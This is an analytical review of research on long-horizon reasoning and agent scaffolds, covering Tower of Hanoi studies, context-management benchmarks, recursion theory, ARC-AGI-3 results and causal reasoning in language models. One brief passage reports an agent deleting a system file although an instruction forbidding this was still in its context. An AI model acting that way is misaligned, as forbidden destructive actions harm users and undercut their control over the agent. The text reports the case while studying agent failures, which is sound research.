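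In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They made the puzzles larger and checked every move with a simulator. Models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both kinds scored zero on the largest. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise to planning tasks.

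*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the experiments could not distinguish a failure to reason from a failure to write out a very long answer. It also objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross under rules about who may be left with whom, and six or more pairs cannot cross in the three-person boat that the experiment used for larger groups. Marking a model wrong on an unsolvable puzzle gives no evidence of how well it reasons.

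The objection about solvability is decisive for the puzzles it covers, but output limits explain only part of the Hanoi results. If each move takes ten tokens to write, a solution exceeds 64,000 tokens only from 13 disks upwards. Models began to fail at around seven disks, which takes 127 moves. The *Comment* suggests that models have some awareness of their limits. They may therefore have given up early on the larger puzzles, but this is a less plausible explanation for failures on puzzles whose solutions fit easily within the limit.

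Compounding errors are a better explanation for the smaller puzzles. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve puzzles with five disks 73% of the time, six disks 53%, seven 28%, eight 8% and ten almost never. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the probability of success. A small, constant error rate therefore looks like a sudden collapse when the results are plotted against the number of disks.

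Sinha and colleagues favour this explanation. They point out that models follow the correct procedure for many moves before going wrong, so the models must know it. This would also explain why giving them the explicit algorithm did not help, since they would already have known it. But it doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues were right that these models could not reliably carry out a long exact procedure, though this is a weaker conclusion than that they cannot plan.

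### A million moves without an error

If execution was the problem, a scaffold that catches errors should solve it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a scaffold, called MAKER. It solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call handles one move and receives only the information needed for it. Its answer includes the resulting state of the puzzle, which the scaffold passes to the next call. No call receives the history of earlier moves, so mistakes in that history can't influence it.

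Splitting the task does not remove errors by itself, since a model with 99% accuracy would still make about 10,000 mistakes. MAKER therefore asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of every other answer. If the correct answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

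With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves, which leaves only a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle. Increasing *k* to 4 reduces the errors to about one in 96 million moves and raises the chance of success to 98.9%. This requires at least four calls per move, or more than four million in total.

Voting works only if the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one. If a model consistently misreads a certain position, more votes will confirm its mistake. MAKER reduces this risk by discarding answers with a suspicious structure, such as a faulty format, because their reasoning is also more likely to be wrong. The subtasks also have to be small. At 99% accuracy per move, a call producing 69 moves would be right slightly less than half the time. If the votes were split between only two answers, the wrong one would then be more likely to win, however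 large a lead the vote required.

Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without reasoning were good enough for this. But they assumed that somebody had already defined what counts as a step, and they describe how to find the best decomposition automatically as an open question. The Tower of Hanoi divides into moves, and a short program can solve it. For a task like migrating a company's database, working out what the steps are, and what information each one requires, is much of the planning. MAKER shows that a scaffold can make execution almost perfectly reliable once someone has defined the steps.

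### Notes, summaries and subtasks

Most agents can't reduce their context to a single state as MAKER does, because it isn't clear in advance which facts later steps will need. Their scaffolds manage context more loosely.

The simplest way to keep the context short is to delete old material, such as the output of earlier tool calls. Compaction keeps more information by replacing the history with a summary, and note-keeping does so by storing facts in a file that the model can read later. The scaffold can also give a subtask to a second model call, often called a subagent, which starts with an empty context and returns only its result. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that calls the tools and returns only the processed output.

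Each method can lose important information. A summary may leave out a detail that seemed minor at the time. Notes contain only what the model wrote down, and a subagent receives only the context its caller passes to it. A program processes long outputs without showing them to the model, which works well for counting low-stock products in a shop but badly if an output contains an unexpected warning.

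*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measured how much these methods help on 15 office-style tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails and entering them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed the same while the data in the environment grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. With a basic ReAct scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 96.0% to 14.7%, GPT-5.2's from 72.0% to 21.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 78.7% to 6.7%.

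Some failures came from stopping too soon. In one run, the agent had to find all products in a shop that met certain criteria, but it fetched only the first 100 of more than 200, found no match and finished as if it had seen them all. Another run failed differently. The agent correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 but later wrote it down as 2.46.

In this test, adding data lengthens the context and usually also gives the agent more courses to look up and more entries to copy, so it has more chances to make a mistake. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both the crowded context and the ordinary compounding of errors over more steps.

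The table shows accuracy in per cent with 128,000 tokens of data.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic scaffold | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Deleting old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Deleting old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Telling the model how much context is left | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Note-keeping | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
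| Programmatic tool calling | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Each figure comes from 75 runs, so small differences mean little. Compaction gained two successful runs with DeepSeek and Gemini and lost two with GPT-5.2. It let DeepSeek continue far beyond its context window, generating and reading about 1.5 million tokens per task instead of 191,000, but nearly all of this extra work was wasted.

Programmatic tool calling was the only method that clearly helped all the models. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 34.0% to 40.0% with it, and to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version. It probably helps because it saves context and because a loop in a program goes through every page of a product list without stopping early. The second benefit is similar to that of handing the search for a plan to a classical planner.

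A more elaborate scaffold can also lower accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Agent framework, its accuracy fell from 34.0% to 26.7%. On some tasks, the model started many subagents without giving them the tools they needed. The subagents found nothing, and the model had to start again with much of its context used up.

### How far recursion can go

Subagents become more powerful if they can call subagents of their own. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies the simplest system of this kind. A model can open a new context for a subtask (a call) or close that context and send back only the answer (a return). Contexts waiting for an answer stay in external storage.

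The Tower of Hanoi shows how this saves space. To move 20 disks to the third peg, a model can move the top 19 to the middle peg, move the largest disk to the third, and then move the 19 on top of it. Moving 19 disks is a smaller version of the same problem, so the model can call itself to do it. At most 20 contexts are open at once, and each only has to store its place in a three-step procedure. The model still has to get more than a million moves right, so errors remain a problem.

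Yang and colleagues prove how much difference this makes in general. Let *S* be the maximum context length the model may use at any moment, where *S* must be at least the length of the input.

- A model that writes one continuous chain of reasoning can solve only problems that a standard computer could solve in roughly *S*² steps.
- A model that can also summarise and delete can solve every problem that a computer could solve with about *S* units of memory. No other way of managing a single context does better.
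- A recursive model with unlimited nesting can solve every problem that a computer could solve in a number of steps exponential in *S*.

One way to prove the result for recursion is to have the model reconstruct a computation through calls that each answer one small question, such as which symbol is in square *j* of the computer's memory at step *t*. The answer depends on only a few squares at step *t* − 1, so the model calls itself to find their contents, and so on back to the start. Each context needs only the input, the question and a few symbols. Even in a computation of a trillion steps, the step number fits in 40 binary digits.

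If the number of nested levels is fixed, recursion can solve no more problems than summarising can. So an agent whose subagents cannot call others has no theoretical advantage over one that summarises perfectly. Once an agent has unlimited recursion, more complicated control software does not increase the range of problems it can solve with the same context.

These results show only that a suitable model exists in principle. Training might not find it, and the results assume that it never makes a mistake. The recursive calls may have to be nested exponentially deep, and the system may compute the same answers repeatedly unless it stores them. Recursion also cannot help with a document too long for the model to read, because each call must still be given whatever input it needs.

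Yang and colleagues then trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model to use recursion to decide whether a set of logical conditions could all be true together. It picked a value for one variable, called itself on the simplified problem, and tried the opposite value if that failed. On problems harder than any in its training, it scored 64%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 50% for guessing. However, only the small model was trained specifically for this task, so the comparison doesn't show how much recursion contributed.

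Their experiment with Go on a 4×4 board is a fairer test. Three models of the same size learned to reproduce the searches of an exact Go program. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model reproduced the whole search correctly in 38.5% of cases, compared with 5.6% for a model that could summarise within a single context and 1.0% for one that wrote a continuous chain. This is good evidence that recursion helps a model extend a procedure it has learned. But the Go program had already divided each search into subtasks, so, as in MAKER, the models didn't have to discover the decomposition.

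### What goes wrong in longer work

Practical tasks rarely come already broken into subtasks, and agents fail at them for several reasons at once. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies these failures with a benchmark called HORIZON, which lengthens tasks in controlled stages by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms.

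Success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came very early on websites and later in databases and operating systems. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, and each stage added a similar number of steps, the largest drops would come first. The pattern instead suggests that the risk of an error grows as a task gets longer, or that agents can recover from a few errors but not from many.

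A language model sorted the failures into seven types. Agents missed changes in the environment, misread instructions, made false assumptions, planned badly, built on their own earlier errors, lost information that no longer fitted in the context, or ignored information that was still there. Wang and colleagues report that planning and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer, but their overall chart of failure types combines tasks of all lengths, so it doesn't show how the mix changes with length. The categories are also hard to apply consistently. Two experts who labelled the same 40 runs had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

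Scaffold designers need to distinguish between information an agent has lost and information it has ignored. If an agent has lost track of which files belong to the user because that output dropped out of its context, a notes file can solve the problem. In one of the researchers' examples, however, an agent deleted a system file although the instruction not to touch such files was still in its context. Storing a second copy of the instruction may not help much in that case. The scaffold would be safer if it repeated the instruction just before a risky action or blocked the command.

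The same difficulties appear in everyday projects. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested frontier models on 32 projects collected from people with varied backgrounds, in a simulated world with 70 web applications. A project can take thousands of steps, and its later stages depend on earlier decisions, calculations and files. The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal scaffold and 38.5% with a fuller one, but no combination of model and scaffold completed a whole project.

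The zero is less surprising than it sounds, because an agent that completes each subtask with a probability of 38.5% would finish fewer than one project in a hundred even if each project had only five subtasks. Agents did substantially worse on the same subtasks inside a project than in isolation, under identical scoring, and this result is more informative. A long, crowded context may be partly responsible. Agents probably also do worse because they have to build on their own earlier work, including any mistakes.

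Software agents face this problem too. Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine frontier models chains of 5 to 15 programming requests, where each request started from the code the agent had written so far. The best model solved 18.5% of the 69 chains, and 38 were not solved by any model. An agent that completed each request 84.5% of the time would finish a chain of ten only about 18.5% of the time, so the agents may be fairly good at each request and still seldom finish a chain.

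However, agents can complete some large projects. In *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, models reimplemented entire programs without access to the original source code. The original program's behaviour defines what the new one should do, so the goal doesn't change halfway through and the agent doesn't have to reconstruct it from months of conversation.

*Take It From Here* (Chen, 2026) tested six combinations of model and scaffold on 37 programming tasks in which an agent takes over someone else's project. Each agent received the project, a new request and the full history of earlier conversations, from which it had to work out which requirements still applied. On average, the agents delivered everything correctly in 4.95% of cases. When they received a correct list of the requirements instead, so they had nothing to remember or reconstruct, the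 rate rose only to 8.11%. Their programs nearly always ran, and 91% passed the tests for existing features, but only 9% passed the tests for the requested changes. Better memory would therefore have prevented only a small share of the failures, because the agents usually failed to make the changes even when they knew exactly what to change.

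## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment

A record of past events helps an agent only if the agent can use it to predict what will happen next. An agent that notes "I pulled the red lever and the red door opened" has remembered one event. If it concludes that every lever opens the door of the same colour, it has formed an abstraction that it can use in rooms it has never seen.

Scaffolds can store abstractions for later use. Voyager (2023), an early example, used GPT-4 to play Minecraft. The model wrote a short program for each new task and revised it until it worked in the game. The scaffold then saved the program in a skill library and retrieved it for similar tasks, so a program for mining iron could become one step in making an iron tool. But GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training text, so Voyager is better evidence of reusing procedures than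 of discovering rules.

### Games without instructions

Background knowledge helps much less on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 new games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 and describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which cells form an object, or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. In classical planning terms, the player receives neither a domain file nor a goal, and has to discover both by acting and then find a plan.

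Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea. Later levels combine that idea with new mechanics, so an agent that only remembers its winning moves gains little. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public finished it on their first attempt.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the agent's score for the level is

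min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

The baseline is the upper median among the people who completed the level. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on, and unfinished levels score zero. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first two levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions on the third and never finishes the fourth. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 21, or about 18%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can improve its score by reasoning and running code before it experiments.

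At launch, the official leaderboard allowed no tools and only a short, general prompt, because the foundation wanted to know how models cope with problems nobody has prepared them for. A scaffold can defeat that purpose by containing the solutions. To show this, the foundation released a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A builder can also write general advice for games of this kind into a scaffold, in which case the score partly measures the builder's intelligence.

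No frontier model reached 1% under these conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. These scores come from 55 "semi-private" games, which the foundation uses to test models through their developers' interfaces. Another 55 games are fully private, and 25 easier ones are public.

The foundation also hired researchers to build scaffolds with access to three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the whole public set. With a scaffold from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87, but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. The foundation concluded that gains from such scaffolds do not carry over to unseen games.

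The example supports a weaker conclusion. TR87 was not among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the Duke scaffold helped with at least one new game. It let the model run Python code on the record of its past moves, which is useful in many games. The failure on BP35 may have been due as much to the model as to the scaffold. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) later reported that the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level of all 25 public games, including BP35, in a scaffold with no game-specific rules.

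### How models settled on wrong rules

The next two models did no better at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The ARC Prize Foundation examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a strategy written for the game, and a human checked the findings.

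Most often, a model noticed an effect without finding the rule behind it. In a painting game called cd82, Opus 4.7 saw by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined these observations to work out that it could copy the pattern shown in the corner by turning the container the right way and then pouring, and it scored 0% on the game.

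The models also mistook new games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as the arcade game Breakout and wasted moves testing whether it worked that way.

Models sometimes won a level while misunderstanding its rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions, acting on the false rule that a click teleported its piece to a new place. That was enough to win the first level, but the second required pushing pieces into matching shapes. The early win had reinforced the false rule, and the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

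Opus 4.7 tended to adopt a theory quickly and act on it even when it was false, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea and then abandon it. In ar25, for example, GPT-5.5 noticed that objects moved as mirror images of each other, but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize says Opus compressed its observations into the wrong rule and GPT-5.5 failed to compress them at all. The standard tests did not return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so it comes from a separate test mode and may not exactly match what the model did in the scored games.

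### Keeping what the model had worked out

GPT-5.5's habit of starting over may have come partly from the test software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and its brief comments on them, but not the ideas and plans that had led to them, so it had to interpret the game afresh on every turn.

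The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so this left room for about 40 frames. According to Rodionov's figures, the human baseline is at least 300 actions on nine of the public levels. The agent could therefore lose the observations that revealed a rule long before it had finished using that rule.

OpenAI turned on both retained reasoning and compaction for GPT-5.6 Sol. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so a conclusion from turn 10 is still available at turn 30. Compaction summarises an overlong history instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

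OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its leaderboard score indicated, and it doesn't report a separate score for each setting. But neither setting gives the model any information about the games, so the gain cannot come from hints. GPT-5.6 Sol could already find many of the rules, but the official harness kept making it lose them.

### GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize now reports two kinds of official score, which differ in what the model can keep from one move to the next (*ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*). With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had done.

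ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both on the semi-private games. The scores are percentages at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
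| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Raising the effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. A likely explanation is that the model spent most of its long reasoning in the Standard runs reconstructing what it had already worked out on earlier turns. The costs support this explanation, since at high effort the Standard run cost about $41,000 and the Provider Adapter run about $19,000.

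GPT-6 Astra also learned the games with little experimentation. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they won. Models that try many moves blindly still need that much, but GPT-6 Astra generally played efficiently once it understood a game.

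The model's notes show some of the abstractions it used. In one game, it used the shorthand "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for changing the lengths of two mechanisms, identified by colour number. In another, it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record that a player was at that position, carrying nothing and facing west. A line like this replaces 4,096 coloured cells with the few facts that matter for the next move. It serves the same purpose as the list of facts in a PDDL task file, except that the model had to decide what the facts were.

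Newer models score higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Standard score, 81.2%. The best result with a minimal harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about eight months, and better models must account for most of that rise.

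### Public scores and scaffold claims

Some of the most striking claims about scaffolds compare scores from different sets of games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares its result for Claude Opus 5 with the model's official score of 30.16%. The official score comes from the semi-private games, while the Strands run covered 25 games, the same number as the public set. NVIDIA (2026) similarly credits its agent system with raising Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but the 100% came from the public games.

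Public and semi-private scores are not comparable because the public games are easier and anyone building a scaffold or training a model can study them. With the same official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, and Opus 4.8 scored 4.8% and 1.5%. The 70-point differences therefore do not measure what the scaffolds added.

The Strands result is still informative because its scaffold is quite general. The scaffold gave Opus 5 each frame only as text and let it search the game's history and write scripts to analyse it. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games and completed every level.

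A fairer comparison keeps the model and the games the same. GPT-5.6 Sol has been tested on the public games in several papers, including *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, and *Tycho* by Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026). Zeng and Wang's team calls its scaffold Schema.

| Scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games (%) |
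|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3 |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3 |
| NVIDIA-labs OO Agents | 85.1 |
| Schema | 95.4 |
| Rodionov's scaffold, rules kept as text | 96.0 |
| Rodionov's scaffold, rules kept as a tested program | 98.8 |
| Tycho | 100.0 |

The ranking near the top means little. Schema reran its weakest games and kept the better result, the teams set different limits on the number of actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were public. But the jump from 38.3% to 85.1% and above is too large for these details to explain. The last five scaffolds all let the model write and run code during a game, while the first two did not.

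### Finding the rules with code

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later scaffold from the Duke group, shows how little software this requires. The scaffold adds only a log to an ordinary coding agent. After each move, it records the action, the resulting frame and the model's short plan, and it never deletes anything. The model can search the log or run programs on it, for example to list every past action that raised the score.

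Adding the log raised scores on the public games by an average of 18 points across several frontier models, compared with the same coding agent without the log, which could still keep its own notes. GPT-5.5's score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%, with a limit of 500 actions per game.

Fox and colleagues then varied the tools. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read the log. Text search raised this to 27.2% and Python to 38.3%, while letting the model write and edit files added only another 2.9 points. Deleting the model's own files after every turn hardly affected its score as long as the log remained. A complete record and the means to analyse it therefore helped much more than notes. This makes sense because an agent that does not yet know the rules does not know which observations to note.

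The log helped most where the current frame did not reveal the rules. In m0r0, the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and 34.2% on average without it. Without being asked to model the game, it wrote functions that predicted the effect of each move and used them to search for routes of more than 50 actions.

GPT-6 Astra went further in the same scaffold. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then one that included combat, one that included moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what it observed. ARC Prize rightly credits these results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no way to run code.

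If models write such programs on their own, a scaffold may not need to require them. Rodionov tested this by giving the same coding agent four sets of instructions. The first required the agent to describe the rules in text but let it run code whenever it liked. The second also required it to maintain a program that simulated the game. The third added repeated prompts to simplify the program by replacing special cases with shared rules, and the fourth also required the agent to check that the program reproduced every recorded frame.

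| Model and effort | Text | Program | With simplification | With replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Replay checks gave the highest score in every setting, but used about two to three times as many tokens as the text version. The version with checks also included templates, which may explain part of its higher score. Prompts to simplify, which push the model towards abstraction, raised the score in three of the four settings. They lowered it in the weakest setting, perhaps because an agent that has not yet found a stable rule can damage a partly correct one by simplifying it. Each cell is a single run of 25 games, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The effect of the model is much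 clearer. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34% in the first row to 73% in the last.

### Testing a rule, and finding the goal

In the best runs, models did something close to scientific experimentation. Lehmann and colleagues describe GPT-5.6 Sol playing a late level of ka59, the game in which Opus 4.7 had won by accident. In earlier levels, every piston had extended downwards, and the model's program assumed they always would. The model searched all 6,888 states the program could reach and found no way to win, which suggested that a rule was wrong. It then guessed that a piston extends away from the surface it is attached to.

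The first move of the model's new plan also tested its guess, because the old and new rules predicted different frames. The new rule was right. The twelfth move showed that a piston could carry a piece upwards through a barrier, which had been unclear until then. The model finished the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

An agent that knows what every action does can still fail if it doesn't know the goal. In sk48, Opus 4.8 wrote a program that reproduced every move it had observed. But it had never seen a level end, so it had to guess the goal from pictures at the edge of the screen. It made long, correct plans for reaching one wrong goal after another, and used 314 actions without completing a level.

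A more systematic comparison gave a similar result. Tycho can repair the model's program automatically whenever a prediction fails. With Opus 4.8, the programs predicted 88% of moves correctly under automatic repair, compared with 16% when the model decided when to ask for repairs. But the score was lower with automatic repair, at 83.1% compared with 88.5%. Each figure comes from one run, so automatic repair may not be worse. Still, the much more accurate programs brought no visible benefit, probably because the model was already tracking most of what it needed in its own reasoning.

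Newer models need this help even less. In November 2026, Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Every combination of model and method averaged at least 98.7% on the public games, even without a simulation program. The two GPT models used 2 to 6% fewer actions with a simulation program than without one. The Claude models almost never used the program-building tools unless the scaffold did so for them.

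### Storing skills within a game

*Continual Harness* (Karten) applies Voyager's idea to games with unknown rules. The model can save memories and small Python programs, and can change its own instructions. After a level ends or the agent gets stuck, a separate model call rereads the history and corrects what the agent has stored. Each memory has a confidence rating from 1, an untested guess, to 5, a rule that several observations have confirmed. The ratings make the agent less likely to treat an early guess as a fact, as Opus 4.7 did in ka59.

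With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Continual Harness scored 20.5% on the public games, and 62% of its actions came from saved programs. Hermes, another scaffold, scored 8.3% with the same model. Hermes could save skills too, but the model rarely did so and kept rewriting similar code. Hermes completed more levels, 70 against 64, but averaged 15.3 times the human number of actions on those levels, compared with 1.5 times for Continual Harness. The scoring formula squares the ratio of human actions to the model's actions, so a level that takes 15.3 times the human number earns less than half a per cent.

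The gap in efficiency is somewhat exaggerated, because Continual Harness stopped whenever it reached five times the baseline on a level, and Hermes did not. This cutoff hardly affects the difference in scores, since completing a level that slowly earns almost nothing. The two scaffolds differ in other ways, so the result does not show how much the saved skills contributed.

Smaller open models can use similar methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 ARC Prize competition that ran on a single graphics card without internet access. The entry kept confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, and scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices together. One of the two selected entries used additional reinforcement learning.

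### Did the scaffolds supply the abstraction?

The scaffolds mostly let models keep and use abstractions they formed themselves. Retained reasoning, compaction and PRO-LONG's log don't supply the rules of any game. A model that could not generalise from its observations would gain little from having more of them. The gains from these scaffolds therefore fit the view that a scaffold can reveal an ability the model already has.

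Some scaffolds contributed more. NVIDIA-labs OO Agents tells the model to reduce each frame to a few important fields, predict how they will change and compare the prediction with the result. Tycho's instructions list possible meanings of symbols at the edge of the screen, such as timers or remaining lives. People supplied these ideas about how to study a game and what games usually contain. The model still had to find the rules of each game, and the strong results without such instructions suggest that current models seldom need them.

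The Provider Adapter is the fairer test of whether a model can discover rules, because people who play the games do not forget their thoughts after every move. The Standard harness also tests whether the model can condense those rules into notes. ARC Prize can reasonably object that the Standard harness already provides all the information a player needs. On this view, GPT-6 Astra scores 37 points lower there because it fails to write down what matters, and recognising what matters is part of abstraction.

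The abilities may also come partly from practice on similar games. A developer could generate thousands of imitation games and train a model on them. The foundation suspects that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3 once used the correct numbers for the colours in ARC-AGI-2 puzzles although the prompt had not mentioned them. The semi-private games differ from the public ones by design, which makes such training less useful. There is no evidence that such training explains GPT-6 Astra's score, but outsiders cannot inspect the model's training data.

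### What deterministic games leave out

In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, so a single failed prediction shows that a rule is wrong or that the agent has overlooked something. Most rules outside such games hold only some of the time. For example, if a treatment raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60%, a trial needs nearly 400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An agent that does well in the games by dropping a hypothesis after one contrary result would therefore do badly in medicine.

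NetHack, an old dungeon game with random events and permanent death, is harder in this respect. Fox and colleagues scored each game by a human player's estimated chance of winning from the furthest point the agent reached. GPT-6 Astra's best published game scored 20.6% in a basic scaffold without tools. When GPT-5.6 played five games in a row, its best score averaged 24.5% with PRO-LONG's log and 13.5% without it. The five games used the same random seed, so the agent may have learned the layout of that dungeon as well as how to play. Randomness is only one reason for the low scores, since a game can last more than 10,000 actions and a single error can end it.

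In these games, the agent also doesn't have to separate causes from coincidences in other people's data. It chooses every move, and nothing changes between moves, so each new frame shows the result of an intervention. A doctor or an economist often has only records of other people's choices, where confounding is a constant risk. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games, with their fixed mechanics and goals, do not represent the complexity of the real world.

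## Answering causal questions from text and existing data

An economist who wants to know whether schooling raises earnings can't change people's schooling and watch what happens. She works from records of people's lives and from earlier findings. A language model answering the same question works from the data it receives and the causal claims in its training text. As the supplement example showed, two causal models can fit the same records equally well, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the world.

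### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig et al., 2023) argues that language models get causal questions right by repeating causal statements they have read. A scientist can measure altitude and temperature in many places and infer that one affects the other. A model can get the same answer from an encyclopedia article, but the paper does not count this as understanding.

Their argument starts from the theorem that observations are generally not enough to answer questions about interventions. Training text can still teach a language model what an intervention would do, even if text is just another kind of observation, because it also reports what other people have discovered. Suppose one structural causal model describes the world, where a country's wealth raises both its chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. A second describes what people write, and one of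 its variables is the causal graph of the first. Observing the second is then enough to answer questions about interventions in the first. A language model that has read about the role of wealth can correctly predict that handing out chocolate won't produce laureates.

This is a convincing account of how a model can know causal facts without experimenting. Zečević and colleagues also make a much stronger conjecture, that a model answers a causal question correctly only if the answer was in its training data. They consider tracing the relevant facts through the training data nearly infeasible, so they tested only how well models answered.

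GPT-3 correctly answered 45% of 20 questions about causal chains, such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?" GPT-4 got all of them right, but an earlier version of the paper may have been in its training data. On a smaller test of six questions with invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got all six. There is no text about what a quab causes, so GPT-4 must have applied a general rule about chains. The rule is simple, but this is still evidence against the stronger conjecture.

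*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023) had reported more impressive results. Language models given only the names of two variables identified which one causes the other more accurately than statistical methods that use measurements of those variables. The models also did well on counterfactual questions.

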